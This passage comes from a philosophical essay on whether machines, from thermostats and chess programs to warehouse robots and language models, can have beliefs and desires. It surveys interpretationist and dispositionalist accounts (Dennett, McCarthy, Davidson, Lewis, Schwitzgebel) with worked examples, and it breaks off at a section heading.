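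The chess program records the positions of the pieces, updates the record after each move and reasons from it. For Cummins, a belief has to be a representation that can serve as a premise in reasoning and be assessed against evidence. The record of the board comes close to meeting these conditions, but the instruction about the queen doesn't. He used appliance repair to show that the distinction has practical effects. When an appliance won't start, a novice has to remember that unplugged appliances don't start and infer that the plug is worth checking, while an expert just checks the plug. They do the same thing, but the novice is slower and tends to make different mistakes.

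Cummins also describes information that is partly outside the system. His example is a set of directions to his house that mentions only turns and landmarks, such as a parked Chevy. The directions do not state where he lives, and a reader could find out only by following them or tracing them on a map. But anyone who followed them and ended up at the bus depot could rightly complain that they were wrong. The early queen could have a similar explanation. Suppose the program uses poor tactics to control the centre of the board, and good opponents respond by forcing it to bring out its queen to protect its knights. Cummins remarks that getting the queen out is then really the opponent's goal.

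This case is harder for Dennett than the one about the rubber band. The designer's remark about the queen would predict the program's play well against good players, but it would often fail against beginners, because the program has no preference for early queen moves. Dennett could reply that the best interpretation must cover games against all kinds of opponents, and that on this interpretation the program has bad ideas about the centre. This is a good reply, but it means that a run of successful predictions is not enough to establish an undesigned belief. The observer also has to consider what the system would do in other surroundings.

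### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", distinguished legitimate ascriptions of belief from useful ones. Ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. Ascription is most straightforward for simple machines whose structure we know, but it is most useful for things whose structure we know very little about.

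Someone who has a program's full code could in principle simulate it instead of ascribing beliefs to it. But the simulation might be a billion times too slow, and the program's current state might be hidden even if its code is not. McCarthy added that engineers can often diagnose a fault as a false belief and then look for the code responsible. He thought that the beliefs engineers ascribed would probably be close to the structure the designer had in mind. The queen program is an exception, but his method of diagnosis should be most helpful for programs of this sort.

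McCarthy's conditions for ascribing beliefs apply to a machine's beliefs as a whole. He wrote B(s, p) to mean that the machine believes sentence p when it is in state s. B is thus a complete scheme for assigning beliefs to the machine's states. He thought it impossible to define one such scheme for all machines. Instead he proposed a test for judging schemes, β(W, M, B), which means that B is a good scheme for machine M in world W. The sentences belong to the observer's language, and the machine need not contain them. A scheme is better to the extent that:

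- the beliefs include the more obvious consequences of other beliefs
- new beliefs come from observation, communication or plausible inference, and do not change too quickly
- the beliefs are consistent with one another
- the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals
- anything the machine asserts is among its beliefs, unless it has a goal that involves lying
- it uses as few beliefs as will account for the machine's behaviour and internal changes.

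McCarthy applied these conditions to a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too hot. He attributed to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. The beliefs are consistent, come from observation and lead to actions that serve the goal. The thermostat does no reasoning, has no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo, and need not understand the concept of "too cold". McCarthy admitted that people can understand a thermostat without attributing these beliefs to it, and that he was partly trying to provoke those who thought such talk sloppy. But he saw a modest benefit in attributing them, because the same three beliefs describe thermostats that measure temperature in different ways.

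The queen belief partly meets McCarthy's conditions. It is economical, since it accounts for many openings, and it makes the program's moves reasonable if the program wants to win. But it doesn't come from anything the program has observed, and nothing in the story suggests that any number of defeats would change it. McCarthy also required that an ascription convey information by distinguishing the machine's state from other states it could be in, or from the states of other machines. If the program always has the belief, ascribing it can't distinguish one of the program's states from another, but it does distinguish the program from its rivals, which is how the designer used it.

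### Too many believers

The philosopher John Searle found the idea of a thermostat with beliefs comical. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a passage in which he recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy named three, and Searle said that he admired his courage. A serious objection is that any theory that gives beliefs to thermostats must be wrong. Searle could not answer Dennett by saying that a thermostat's states get their meaning from its makers, because Dennett thought that our own states get their meaning from evolution in much the same way.

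Dennett himself raised a worse case. We could say that the lectern in a lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then predict, correctly, that it will stay put. Dennett replied that we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs and desires to fit, so treating it as a rational agent gives us no new predictive power.

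This reply rules out beliefs for the lectern, but its implications for the thermostat are less clear. Engineers can predict a thermostat perfectly well from the design stance. If that were enough to deny it beliefs, then Nozick's Martians, who can predict us perfectly well from the physical stance, could deny that we have any. *Real Patterns* suggests a better test, which is how much shorter a description becomes when it mentions beliefs and desires. No description of the lectern is shorter than "it stays put". For the thermostat, "heating on below 19 degrees, off above 21" is about as short as any account of its beliefs. For the chess player in the Life world, the description becomes immensely shorter, whether or not a Martian needs the shorter version. The comparison has to be with the best description from a simpler stance rather than with the bit map, because even the frames of bar code,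 which have no beliefs, can be described more briefly than by a bit map.

Dennett did not entirely exclude the thermostat from the class of believers. Its "belief" that the room is too cold is hardly about temperature, because the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if connected to different equipment. But engineers could let it see people shivering, teach it enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and have it buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything else without changing how it works, and makes its states more definitely about heat and this particular room. Dennett said that there is "no magic moment" at which the device begins to represent the world. People who think that a thing either has beliefs or lacks them will find this unsatisfying, but they then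 have to say which addition turned the thermostat into a believer.

### Why Dennett resisted the labels

In *True Believers*, Dennett described two opposing views of belief. On one, asking whether someone has a certain belief is like asking whether they have a virus, an objective question about what is inside them. On the other, it is like asking whether they have style, and the answer depends on the asker's interests. Dennett tried to combine the two views by holding that belief is perfectly objective, but that one can discern it only by taking the intentional stance.

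Dennett therefore accepted parts of realism, as defined earlier, and rejected others. He agreed that beliefs affect what happens. He pointed out that a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window would draw more people in New York than in Tokyo, and that the best explanation is that more people in New York would come to believe they could get a free lunch there. Changing the colour of the letters would matter much less. But he did not think that each belief had to be a separate thing in the head, or that its content was always definite. If someone is deceiving themselves, for example, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe, and rival interpretations may be equally good. So he was a non-realist about beliefs as robust inner states, but he never thought that belief attributions were just convenient falsehoods.

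Dennett's favourite comparison for beliefs was the centre of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point that nobody could find by taking an object apart, but physicists have good reason to take it seriously. Dennett contrasted it with his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost, which is just as well defined but has no scientific use. Two philosophers criticised the comparison for opposite reasons. Peter Smith complained that centres of gravity are useful fictions, and Fred Dretske complained that they are real.

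Dennett called his position "mild realism" and placed it between Fodor's "industrial-strength Realism" and the view of Richard Rorty, for whom the pattern exists only in the eyes of the beholders. Dennett thought Rorty could not explain why everyday psychology works better than astrology. He said that people have got rich by selling the patterns astrologers see, but never by betting on them. He also thought Fodor and Paul Churchland had both gone far beyond the evidence, Fodor by requiring beliefs to be structures in the brain and Churchland by predicting that neuroscience would do away with beliefs. At the end of *Real Patterns*, he declined to say whether his view was a sort of instrumentalism or a sort of realism, because he thought the view was clearer than either label.

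## How an interpreter assigns beliefs, and why the answer may not be unique

On Dennett's view, the chess program believes that it should get its queen out early, but only if no rival interpretation predicts its play better. So we need to know how an interpreter finds the best interpretation, and what follows if two tie for best. Donald Davidson and David Lewis both described how to build an interpretation from scratch. They were writing about human speakers, but much of the method also applies to robots, where ties are harder to avoid.

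### Interpreting a stranger

In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker, Kurt, without knowing his language, beliefs or desires. He thought she could still tell which sentences Kurt holds true, since people can often see that someone is sincerely asserting something without understanding what is said. She notices that Kurt holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him and not when it is dry. Her evidence consists of many such observations, covering many sentences.

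But Kurt holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes. If "Es regnet" means that it is raining, he believes that it is raining. If it means that it is snowing, he keeps believing that it is snowing when it is raining. The interpreter could give the sentence any meaning if she were willing to attribute strange enough beliefs to Kurt.

Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that Kurt is mostly consistent and, by her own standards, mostly right about the things around him. With his beliefs roughly fixed, she can work out what his sentences mean, then use them to discover his less obvious beliefs. Kurt can still make mistakes, such as taking a sprinkler for rain. But Davidson thought that if an interpreter could find no way to interpret a creature as largely consistent and correct, she would have no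 reason to think it had beliefs at all.

Desires are a third unknown, alongside beliefs and meanings. In later work, Davidson started from a speaker's preferences about which sentences should be true, because these depend on what the sentences mean, how likely the speaker thinks they are to be true, and how much the speaker wants them to be true. He used decision theory, the mathematics of choice under uncertainty, to work out the speaker's beliefs and desires together, and from those what the sentences mean.

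Lewis published his own *Radical Interpretation* in 1974. His interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including those about his brain, and has to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences. Lewis listed several constraints on a good solution, two of which apply even to something that cannot speak. The rationalisation principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis's version of charity requires Karl to believe and want roughly what he ought to, given his life history. This differs from Davidson's charity because someone with misleading evidence ought to believe something false. If a faulty camera has always shown a robot an empty corridor, Lewis's charity favours attributing to it the belief that the corridor is empty, even if the corridor is full of boxes.

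### Why Davidson asked for language

An interpreter could apply Lewis's two constraints to a silent robot without assigning any meanings. Davidson thought this would not reveal any beliefs, because he held that a creature can have beliefs only if it can interpret someone else's speech.

One of his arguments, in *Rational Animals* (1982), concerns a dog that chases a cat and barks up the wrong tree, an oak. We might say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. In his example, the oak is also the oldest tree in sight and the one the cat climbed last time. Nothing the dog does seems to settle whether it thinks the cat went up the oldest tree, whereas a person could accept the sentence "The cat went up the oak" and reject "The cat went up the oldest tree."

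Davidson's other, more ambitious argument starts from the claim that a creature can have beliefs only if it understands that it could be mistaken. Otherwise, he held, it could not be surprised to find that things are not as it thought. Understanding that it could be mistaken requires the concept of belief, which he thought a creature could acquire only by communicating in language, where it has to distinguish how things are from how someone else takes them to be.

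If these arguments worked, dogs and babies would have no beliefs, and neither would the queen program, the thermostat or the hallway robot. The dog argument doesn't support that conclusion. It suggests that the beliefs of a creature without language are coarse, as Dennett said of the thermostat, and a coarse belief could still be a belief. The argument from surprise would rule out all of them if it worked, but it depends on the premise that having beliefs requires a concept of belief. A robot that finds a door locked, corrects its map and takes another route has responded to an error, and it isn't obvious why it must also have thoughts about errors to have beliefs.

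If Davidson was right, only machines that use language could have undesigned beliefs. But he argued in *Turing's Test* (1990) that an interpreter cannot learn what a machine means from a typed conversation alone, because she also needs to know how its words are connected to things in the world.

### A robot and two shelves

Suppose Davidson was wrong to require language, and an interpreter is watching a silent warehouse robot. A part is on shelf A or shelf B, and the robot has time to search only one. The warehouse system gives the robot points for finding the part, and the number of points may differ between the shelves. If the robot searches the wrong shelf, it gets nothing. After many trials, the interpreter finds that the robot searches A whenever the reward at A is at least 3/7 of the reward at B, and otherwise searches B.

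Let p be the robot's degree of belief that the part is on A, so that 1 − p is its degree of belief that the part is on B. Let a and b be how much it values each point it earns at A and at B. If the rewards on offer are R at A and S at B, a rational robot searches A when

p × a × R ≥ (1 − p) × b × S

Dividing both sides by p × a × S turns this into a condition on the ratio of the rewards:

R / S ≥ [(1 − p) / p] × (b / a)

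The interpreter knows that the robot switches shelves when R/S is 3/7, so the right-hand side must equal 3/7. Suppose the robot values success equally on both shelves. Then b/a is 1, so (1 − p)/p is 3/7 and p is 0.7, which means the robot thinks the part is probably on A.

Now suppose p is 0.5. Then (1 − p)/p is 1, so b/a must be 3/7. On this interpretation, the robot thinks the part is equally likely to be on either shelf but values finding it on A 7/3 times as much as finding it on B. With 30 points on offer at A and 70 at B, both interpretations give the shelves equal expected value. The first gives 0.7 × 30 = 0.3 × 70 = 21, and the second gives 0.5 × 7/3 × 30 = 0.5 × 70 = 35.

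Any degree of belief strictly between 0 and 1 will fit if the interpreter adjusts the values to match:

| Belief that the part is on A | Value of success at A, relative to B |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7/27 (about 0.26) |
| 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 7/3 (about 2.33) |
| 0.2 | 28/3 (about 9.33) |

This is a case of indeterminacy, in which rival assignments of beliefs and desires fit a system equally well. Another possibility is that the robot thinks the shelves are equally likely and values them equally, but expects its gripper to work only 3/7 as often at B.

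The robot need not store 0.7 or 7/3. It could multiply the reward at A by seven and the reward at B by three, then compare the results. It might not even contain those numbers, if its engineers trained a neural network to fetch parts quickly and the training happened to make the robot switch at 3/7. Nobody would then have designed it to think that the part is probably on A, or to prefer that shelf.

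### What could break the tie

The interpreter can try to tell the robot's confidence from its preferences by giving it a different choice. In the 1920s Frank Ramsey showed how to measure belief with bets whose prizes a person values equally however the bet turns out. The interpreter could let the robot choose between 50 units of battery charge if the part is on A and 70 units if it is on B, whichever shelf it searches. A robot that is 70 per cent confident in A should take the first bet, because its expected value is 35 units and the second's is 21. A robot that is undecided but likes finding things on A should take the second, because its expected value is 35 units and the first's is 25.

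An interpreter can still keep her estimate of 0.5 if the robot takes the first bet, by saying that battery charge is worth 7/3 as much to the robot when the part is on A. She can do the same with any bet, because whenever she lowers her estimate of how likely the robot thinks a situation is, she can compensate by raising the value she assigns to everything that happens in it.

Watching the robot learn also helps less than one might expect. Suppose a radio tag gives a signal that is three times as likely if the part is on B as if it is on A. For the robot that favours A, the odds on A fall from 7:3 to 7:9, so it should now search A only if the reward there is at least 9/7 of the reward at B. For the undecided robot, the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:3, but once the interpreter includes its taste for shelf A, its threshold is also 9/7, so the two robots still make the same choices.

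Simplicity partly explains why the stubborn interpreter's claim about battery charge is ridiculous, even though it is consistent with everything the robot does. For a single part, one interpretation needs an odd belief and the other an odd preference, so neither is clearly simpler. But suppose the robot fetches 500 parts and has a different threshold for each, which matches how often that part has turned up on each shelf. An interpreter who assumes that the robot cares equally about the shelves can derive all 500 thresholds from the delivery records, while one who assumes that it is always undecided has to list 500 unexplained preferences.

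Lewis's principle of charity also favours beliefs that match the records, since the robot ought to believe what its evidence supports. It is less clear what the robot ought to want. For Karl, Lewis could appeal to basic values that people share, but warehouse robots have no such standard. The natural substitute is the job the robot does for its owners. If they want the part found and don't care where, charity suggests interpreting the robot as valuing the shelves equally, and so as having a belief of 0.7. The robot's design would then help to determine what it believes, even though nobody designed it to have that belief.

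Non-realists can use all of this, because Dennett's test of how much shorter a description becomes is a test of simplicity, and interpretationists count charity as part of good interpretation. Realists can also treat simplicity as a guide to which states are really there, whereas non-realists can say only that the simpler interpretation is better. Non-realists may also have to admit that what counts as simple depends partly on the interpreter's vocabulary.

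The two sides differ most over inner structure. Suppose engineers open the robot and find a stored number for each part, which rises when the part appears on A and which both the search routine and the stock reports use. For this part, the number is 0.7. A realist like Fodor would take this to be the belief, or close to it. Someone who thinks that belief depends only on patterns of behaviour can treat the number as excellent evidence of what the robot would do in untested cases, but cannot say that it makes 0.7 the right answer. Lewis's interpreter can use it freely, because Lewis let her know all the physical facts from the start. If the engineers find only the rule about multiplying by seven and three, that rule does not help any of them.

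Two interpretations may still tie after all of these tests. Lewis refused to accept that two radically different interpretations could both be perfect. If someone proved that his constraints allowed it, he said, this would show only that some constraints were still missing. Davidson was less troubled, and compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which express the same facts in different numbers. The comparison fits the shelves well if beliefs and desires are taken together, because the odds on A multiplied by the relative value of success there equal 7/3 in every row of the table. But people who ask what the robot believes usually want to know whether it thinks the part is on A, and the product doesn't settle that. Dennett would say that there may be no further fact to know.

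### When a machine's states can be read as Bayesian beliefs

So far the interpreter has relied on judgement about what is simple or reasonable. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, define part of her task exactly. They ignore desires and actions and ask when she can consistently treat a machine's internal states as beliefs that change according to Bayes' rule. The rule gives the confidence a reasoner should have in a hypothesis after receiving new evidence.

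For them, a machine is anything with a set of states, a set of possible inputs, and a rule for how each input changes its state, possibly with some randomness. An interpretation adds two things. The first is a map from states to beliefs, where ψ(h | y) is the probability that the machine gives to hypothesis h when it is in state y. The second is a model of how the hidden facts produce the inputs, where φ(s | h) is the probability of input s if h is true. In the simplest case, the hidden facts never change. From the map and the model together one can calculate ψ(s | y), how strongly the machine expects input s. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever input s can take the machine from state y to state y′,

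ψ(h | y) × φ(s | h) = ψ(s | y) × ψ(h | y′)

The left-hand side is the prior belief in h times the probability of the input if h is true. The right-hand side is the overall probability of the input times the new belief in h. The two sides are equal under Bayes' rule, so the condition requires the machine to end up in a state that represents the right new belief.

One of their examples is a machine that does nothing except keep a running total, k. It adds one when it receives +1 and subtracts one when it receives −1. An interpreter can treat it as wondering which of two biased coins is producing its inputs. One coin gives +1 three times in four, and the other gives −1 three times in four. Each +1 should triple the odds on the first coin, which gives

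ψ(first coin | k) = 1 / (1 + 3⁻ᵏ)

At k = 0 the machine is undecided. At k = 1 its confidence in the first coin is 0.75, and at k = 2 it is 0.9. These numbers satisfy the condition. When the total goes from 1 to 2, the left-hand side (0.75 × 0.75) and the right-hand side (0.625 × 0.9) both equal 0.5625. The machine contains no probabilities, and someone might have built it to count people entering and leaving a shop.

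The same counter fits many other interpretations. The interpreter could choose coins that favour one side nine times in ten, or say that the machine started with odds of 7:3 instead of 1:1, and the condition would still hold. The shelf problem recurs here because Bayes' rule specifies how beliefs should change but not where they should start.

Virgo and colleagues also describe a machine that keeps a separate total for each of two inputs, and they interpret it in two ways. Under the first interpretation, the machine is estimating the bias of a single coin, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Under the second, it uses only the difference between its totals to choose between the same two biased coins as before. After 50 inputs of each kind, the machine is nearly certain that the coin is close to fair under the first interpretation, but under the second it is certain that the coin is heavily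 biased and undecided about which way. Both interpretations satisfy the condition exactly. They point out that the machine's own dynamics cannot decide between such interpretations, but leave open that a designer's intention or an evolutionary history could.

Every machine has a trivial interpretation, on which there is only one hypothesis and the machine is always certain of it. Both sides of the equation then reduce to the probability of the input, so the condition holds whatever the machine does, and even a brick could satisfy it. The lectern that can be described as wanting to stay where it is raises a similar problem, and the solution is similar: to ask whether the machine has an interpretation on which different states represent different beliefs.

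Many machines have no interesting interpretation under this condition. Suppose that any input could take a machine from any state to any other, however unlikely some of these changes are. Take a starting state and an input that is possible according to the belief assigned to that state. The condition then fixes a single new belief, which every state the machine might end up in has to represent. Since the machine might end up in any state, all its states represent the same belief. The test may be too demanding for real robots, because electrical noise could in principle flip any part of a memory. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of this would be enough to rule out all the interesting interpretations. An approximate version of the condition would avoid this problem, and the paper suggests developing one.

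The condition is also much more permissive than Davidson's charity in one respect, because it does not require the beliefs to be true. The two-coin interpretation of the counter is just as consistent if the counter's inputs come from shoppers. The condition should allow this if robots can have false beliefs. But meeting the condition shows only that an interpretation is coherent, so the interpreter still needs other reasons to prefer it.

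### New names for new things

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give an interpreter far more to interpret than a counter does. They also meet part of Davidson's demand for language, but not his demand for a visible connection between words and things. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) quotes the philosopher of mind David Chalmers, who writes that language models plausibly have beliefs and desires if interpretationism is correct. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, agrees that interpretationism attributes mental states to AI systems, but concludes that it attributes too many.

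Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use names to argue for attributing these states to language models. The opposing view, which they call bibliotechnism, is that models are something like photocopiers or libraries, which pass on what people have written and have no beliefs of their own. On this view, a model's words have only derived meaning. Lederman and Mahowald defend the view up to a point. A photocopy of "Shakespeare was born in 1564" is about Shakespeare because its words trace back to someone who wrote about him, even if the page blew into the copier by accident. Similarly, when a model composes a new sentence, the words can get their meaning from the training text, as long as the model is sensitive to how people combine words to make sense.

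New names are harder to explain in this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them, and state true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the reaction that ended the Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody in the training text had used it for him. Lederman and Mahowald also describe a clearer case, in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and then talks about them. No earlier writer could have referred to those parts, because they did not exist until the model drew them. Lederman and Mahowald argue that models could do this, but they do not report a trial.

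On a standard theory of names, somebody who introduces a name has to intend it to refer to something. When a model produces a new name, perhaps a human supplied that intention. The company's designers are one candidate, since a thermometer's reading can represent a temperature nobody has thought about because of what its maker intended. Lederman and Mahowald reply by imagining that one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, while another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second team's model could produce meaningful names. They reject the user as the source because a model could receive the same request by chance from a random text generator. Human feedback during training doesn't seem essential either, since models without it also write apparently meaningful text. They take more seriously the idea that readers supply the meaning, but worry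 that a frog whose croak before rain happens to sound like "rain" would then be speaking English.

Lederman and Mahowald think that interpretationists should judge an attribution of beliefs and desires by how accurate its predictions are, how many circumstances they cover and how easy they are to derive. Suppose someone tells a language model that Lu is a professor of French history. If asked, the model will probably say that Lu teaches, does research and reads French. It is far easier to predict these answers by supposing that the model believes what it was told about Lu than by working from its training data and billions of connections. If the model makes up the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, attributing that belief to it is still useful, because one can then predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge. If its answers about Lu kept contradicting one another, there would be no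 such belief to attribute.

The model's intentions would then explain how its new names refer. Lederman and Mahowald claim only that this is some evidence for such intentions, and they admit that a critic could deny that the new names mean anything. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) agree that meaning requires certain intentions, but they think language models cannot plausibly have them and conclude that nothing a model writes has literal meaning. Each side starts from a claim the other rejects, so the argument from names will not persuade someone who is already sure that models have no intentions. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* appeals to design intention after all, so that the names could mean something without our crediting the model with a mind.

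The Robespierre case is indeterminate in its own way, because Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and died on the same day, fits many of the same clues. An interpreter could ask the model who it had in mind, but if she restarted the conversation from the same point several times, it might give different answers. If it did, she would have little reason to say that it had meant one man all along. The picture avoids this problem because the model's drawing shows which parts it has named.

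### What a chatbot wants

If a model has beliefs, an interpreter has to find its desires at the same time. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman wrote an interpretationist guide to this question in 2025. How much behaviour an interpretation must cover depends on which agent is supposed to have the desires. In a comment on a post by pauldfr, a writer who is evidently Goldstein says that he and Lederman treat each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. So if a model plays a pirate for one user and a tax adviser for another, the interpreter does not need to find a single set of desires that explains both.

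Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, starts from much the same view of belief, which he chose in order to give language models the benefit of the doubt. He agrees that no other stance allows people to predict the models' particular answers. But he concludes, more modestly, that the models have only a limited range of mental states and perform only one type of intentional action. He takes the model's aim to concern the conversation itself.

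Frankish asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, and it said he was not. The natural interpretation is that ChatGPT believes Balzac married in Berdychiv and wants to tell the user the truth. On a conversational interpretation, it believes that "Berdychiv" is a suitable reply and wants to give suitable replies. Both interpretations predict the same answers, as the two readings of the shelf robot do, because the difference in desire offsets the difference in belief.

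Frankish follows Dennett in holding that an interpreter should not attribute richer or more specific contents than prediction requires. This seems to favour the conversational reading, which also deals easily with requests for fiction. If a user asks for a speech by someone who thinks the earth is flat, a desire to give suitable replies is enough to explain why the model writes one, whereas an interpreter who attributes a desire to tell the truth must also attribute a desire to play along.

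But the conversational reading has a drawback too. To predict which replies the model will find suitable, an interpreter would normally work out what it takes to be true of Balzac. Otherwise, she has to assign it a separate belief for every question someone might ask about the wedding. She could try using the real facts about Balzac as a shortcut, but this fails when the model is wrong. If it has invented a job at Harvard for Lu, she can predict its next answers only by keeping track of what it has said or supposed about Lu. A defender of the conversational reading could say that the model is only keeping its answers consistent, which is hard to refute while all it does is write replies.

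More varied behaviour would help here, as the battery bets did with the robot. Frankish notes that a chatbot's behaviour is very limited, since it only produces text in response to text. Suppose a user asks a model that can book tickets for one to the town where Balzac was married, and it buys a ticket to Berdychiv. This choice is harder to explain by saying only that "Berdychiv" is a suitable thing to say. An interpreter could insist that the purchase is just another suitable reply, much as she could insist that battery charge is worth more when the part is on shelf A. But she would have to make a similar claim about every other action that depends on where Balzac was married, while a belief about the wedding would explain them all.

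## Dispositionalism: believing as being disposed to act and react

For an interpretationist, the model that buys the ticket believes Balzac married in Berdychiv because the best interpretation of its behaviour includes that belief. Dispositionalists leave out the interpreter and hold that to have the belief is to be disposed to buy that ticket, to name Berdychiv when asked where Balzac married, and to do whatever else is characteristic of someone who believes it.

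A disposition is a tendency to do something under certain conditions. Salt in a dry jar is soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Similarly, a person who is asleep can believe there is beer in the fridge, because of what they would do if they woke up wanting a beer.

### From thin ice to beer in the fridge

On traditional dispositional accounts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, to believe something is to be disposed to behave in certain ways, such as agreeing with it when asked, showing surprise if it turns out to be false, and relying on it when making plans. In a blog post, *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), Schwitzgebel traces the view to Alexander Bain and to pragmatists such as C. S. Peirce and William James. R. B. Braithwaite gave an early version in the 1930s, and Ruth Barcan Marcus defended one in 1990.

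The best-known ancestor of dispositionalism is Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle described a skater who believes the ice is dangerously thin. The skater will say so and draw conclusions from it, but will also skate warily, shudder, imagine disasters and warn other people. An onlooker can't see someone imagining a disaster, although philosophers usually remember Ryle as a behaviourist. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, therefore claims him as a wavering forerunner of a dispositionalism that includes inner experience.

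Dispositionalism resembles functionalism, but it defines a belief only by its effects, whereas functionalism also includes its typical causes. The two views can therefore disagree about the hallway robot's internal state H. A functionalist would hesitate to say that H was about wet floors if worn tyres triggered it just as often. A dispositionalist asks what the robot would do while in H. If it would report a wet floor, expect the floor to dry, and cancel its detour on seeing that the floor was dry, then a worn tyre that triggers H on a dry floor gives the robot a false belief that the floor is wet.

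### Two objections and the liberal answer

In 1957, Roderick Chisholm raised the first standard objection to attempts to define mental states purely in terms of behaviour. What a belief leads someone to do depends on their desires and other beliefs, so Gene can expect rain and still take no umbrella.

The other objection is that someone can hold a belief without acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks that Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet. An American homebody who believes that there is at least one church in Nice may never have occasion to act on that belief. A traditional dispositionalist can say that the Muscovite would speak up if the political climate changed, but the account becomes unwieldy as such conditions accumulate.

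Liberal dispositionalists, including Schwitzgebel, answer Chisholm by giving up the project he attacked, which was to define mental states in non-mental terms. They can therefore say that believing there is beer in the fridge disposes a person to go there if they want a beer. Mentioning the desire would be circular only if they were trying to avoid mental terms. However, their account doesn't help philosophers who wanted a theory of belief to help show that the mind is wholly physical.

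They deal with the Muscovite by counting more than outward behaviour. Schwitzgebel distinguishes three kinds of disposition:

- Behavioural dispositions, such as offering beer to a thirsty guest.
- Phenomenal dispositions, which are dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprise at finding no beer.
- Cognitive dispositions, such as concluding that there is beer in the house.

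The Muscovite silently condemns the purges and privately feels disapproval, and these facts help to make it true that he thinks they are wrong.

Dispositions also have exceptions. Joe may believe there is beer in his fridge but be too stingy to offer any, or keep quiet because speaking would set off a bomb. Schwitzgebel says these circumstances excuse Joe, so his silence does not count against his having the belief. He doubts that anyone could write down a rule for what counts as an excuse, but points out that the same is true of exceptions to scientific and everyday generalisations. For example, traffic in Los Angeles slows at about five o'clock on weekdays, but not if it is a holiday or a freak snowstorm has closed the freeways.

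Schwitzgebel calls the dispositions that people associate with the belief that P its dispositional stereotype. To have the belief is to match the stereotype closely enough, and in the respects that matter in the context. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, not even the disposition to say that P.

### Belief on the surface

*Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel's contribution to the special issue on Posłajko's book, places this account in a wider class. A superficialist about some property holds that certain readily observed facts about a thing entirely determine whether it has that property. Superficialists can differ over which facts count as superficial. One superficialist about cats might count a robot as a cat if it looks and acts enough like one, while another might require a cat's internal organs but not its DNA.

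Schwitzgebel's superficialism holds that the surface facts are what make something a believer. This is a stronger claim than that belief and the surface facts always go together, which a representationalist could accept if only creatures with the right representations were able to behave as believers do. A behaviourist, for whom the surface is outward behaviour, has to say that a solid piece of balsa wood would believe plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted exactly like someone with that belief, even though no real piece of wood could do this. Schwitzgebel counts conscious experience and cognitive dispositions as part of the surface, along with behaviour, but excludes brain states and low-level architecture.

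Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone disposed to act, feel and think in an extraverted way. Something in the extravert's brain explains this, but anyone with the same dispositions would be just as extraverted, however different their brain. He thinks the same is true of believing that plaid dungarees are hideous. The believer would refuse to wear them, feel revolted by them, and think less of the taste of a friend who wore them.

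Schwitzgebel defends this view intuitively by imagining an alien whose internal architecture is as different from ours as possible. It sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees on our internet, recoils, and exclaims something in its own language. It would never buy a pair except as a joke, and inwardly it feels and reasons as a human who hated them would. Schwitzgebel suggests that most people would say the alien believes the dungarees are hideous, and would deny this belief to a creature that had an architecture like ours but none of these dispositions. The example gives less support to the claim that a robot that reads its responses off a lookup table has beliefs, since Schwitzgebel stipulates that the alien has the right experiences and makes the right inferences. Someone who doubts that the robot has beliefs may also doubt that it has those experiences or makes those inferences.

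The pragmatic defence of dispositionalism starts from why people care about beliefs. If you are choosing a birthday present for a friend, you want to know what would delight her, and her cognitive architecture matters only because it affects this. If we kept "belief" for creatures with our architecture and said that everyone else with the same dispositions had "schmeliefs", we would want a third word for what the two groups have in common. That word would be more useful than the other two, especially for new acquaintances whose architecture we don't know. Schwitzgebel concludes that what the groups have in common is what we meant, or should have meant, by "belief" all along.

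Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum have objected that a scientific account of belief must look beneath surface dispositions. Schwitzgebel replies that this would produce a science of human belief, or perhaps mammalian belief, when we also need to ask whether aliens and AI systems have beliefs. He adds that personality psychology is scientific even though it stays at the level of dispositions. His reply gives us a good reason not to make belief depend on contingent details of the human mind. But it does not rule out a more abstract requirement on inner organisation, which a robot or an alien could meet in its own way.

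### Why history drops out

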